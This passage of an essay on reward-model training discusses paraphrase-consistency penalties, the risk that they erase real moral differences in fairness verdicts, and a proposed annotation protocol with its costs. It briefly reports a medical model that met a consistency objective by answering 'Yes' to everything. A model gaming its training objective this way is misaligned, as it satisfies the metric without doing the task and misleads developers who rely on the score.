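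Jeung and colleagues then trained a small model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases. For the most heavily reworded instructions, the share of videos with contradictory scores fell from 20 to 5.7 percent, and the model's average error fell from about 1 point to 0.4. Part of this improvement must come from ordinary training, since the model was also trained on human-verified scores. An existing reward model of similar size, trained on robot videos, gave contradictory scores for 8.6 percent of videos. This suggests that the variance penalty accounts for a few percentage points of the drop, though the two models may differ in other ways.

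Consistency is not enough on its own. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a medical model that was trained only to give equivalent questions the same answer. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which is perfectly consistent but no better than guessing. Adding a penalty for wrong answers solved the problem.

For fairness, that second penalty has to use the human verdicts, which are what the wording affected in the first place. Suppose a reward model predicts the share of people who call an act unfair, and it trains on equal numbers of verdicts about the wage cut and the lost bonus. With squared penalties like those above, the gap between its two predictions shrinks to

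0.41 / (1 + 2α)

With α = 10, the gap is about 2 points. The model predicts 41.5 percent for the wage cut and 39.5 percent for the lost bonus, so it treats both as acceptable to most people. It no longer reproduces the public's majority verdict on the wage cut, solely because the developer labeled the two texts as paraphrases.

Someone therefore has to decide which texts are equivalent before training begins. Jeung and colleagues used three language models for this and discarded a paraphrase if any model flagged a difference in meaning, even an added word like "slowly". In a check against human judgments of 210 paraphrases, the models rejected 24 of the 25 that people had flagged and another 17 that people had accepted. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic paraphrases and small manual checks, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee equivalence.

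Such a filter works well for robots because people rarely disagree about whether two instructions ask for the same radish in the same bowl. A strict filter would probably reject "wage cut" and "lost bonus" as paraphrases, so the penalty would not reduce the framing effect. A looser filter might accept them, and the penalty would remove the effect along with any moral difference between the two acts. The filter's strictness would therefore determine whether the two acts are treated as morally equivalent, without anyone having argued the question.

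### A protocol for one fairness item

A developer could combine the more useful parts of these methods as follows. The two losses in the original bonus pair were not quite equal, so here total pay falls from $55,000 to $50,000 in both versions.

**Version A.** "A company pays each employee a salary of $55,000 a year. Its business has stopped growing. Next year it will cut the salary to $50,000."

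**Version B.** "A company pays each employee a salary of $50,000 a year and a yearly bonus of $5,000. Its business has stopped growing. Next year it will not pay the bonus."

1. Before collecting anything, the developer writes down what the verdicts are for, and whether the assistant should treat the two versions as the same outcome, as different outcomes or as an open question.
2. Each annotator reads one version, chosen at random, and rates separately how fair the decision is to the employees and to the company, then gives an overall verdict. "I have no view" is an allowed answer. The developer stores the exact wording with every verdict.
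3. The annotator states what an employee will earn in total this year and next. Anyone who gets this wrong sees the correct figures and may change the verdict. The developer keeps both answers.
4. Half of the annotators for each version then learn that the company has paid the same total for five years and has never said whether it would continue. They give their verdict again.
5. Everyone reads the other version and answers a question about it before giving a verdict: "Does this company treat its employees in the same way as the first one? If not, what is the difference?" The instructions say that the two verdicts may differ.
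6. A month later, some annotators see their first version again, and others see a new case about a yearly holiday payment.

The developer can then treat the answers according to this table:

| Annotator's answers | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Same verdict on both versions, stable a month later | Use the verdict for both |
| Different verdicts, with a stated difference between the acts | Keep both verdicts, each with its wording and reason |
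| Different verdicts, although the annotator says the acts are the same | Ask which verdict to change; if there is no answer, record "unresolved" and leave it out of reward training |
| Different verdicts on the same version a month later | Give less weight |

The developer reports how many people fall into each row, including those whose answers aren't used for training. A consistency penalty is appropriate only if the decision in step 1 was that the two versions describe the same outcome.

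This is too much work for every item in a large dataset. With 200 people in each of the four groups, the developer could measure how far the extra facts change the gap between the versions to within about 13 points. Those 800 people would each give at least three overall verdicts, for a total of at least 2,400. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per judgment, one item would cost at least $2,400 and perhaps $24,000. A developer could afford this for a few dozen disputed cases and use the results to check the AI judges that label the rest.
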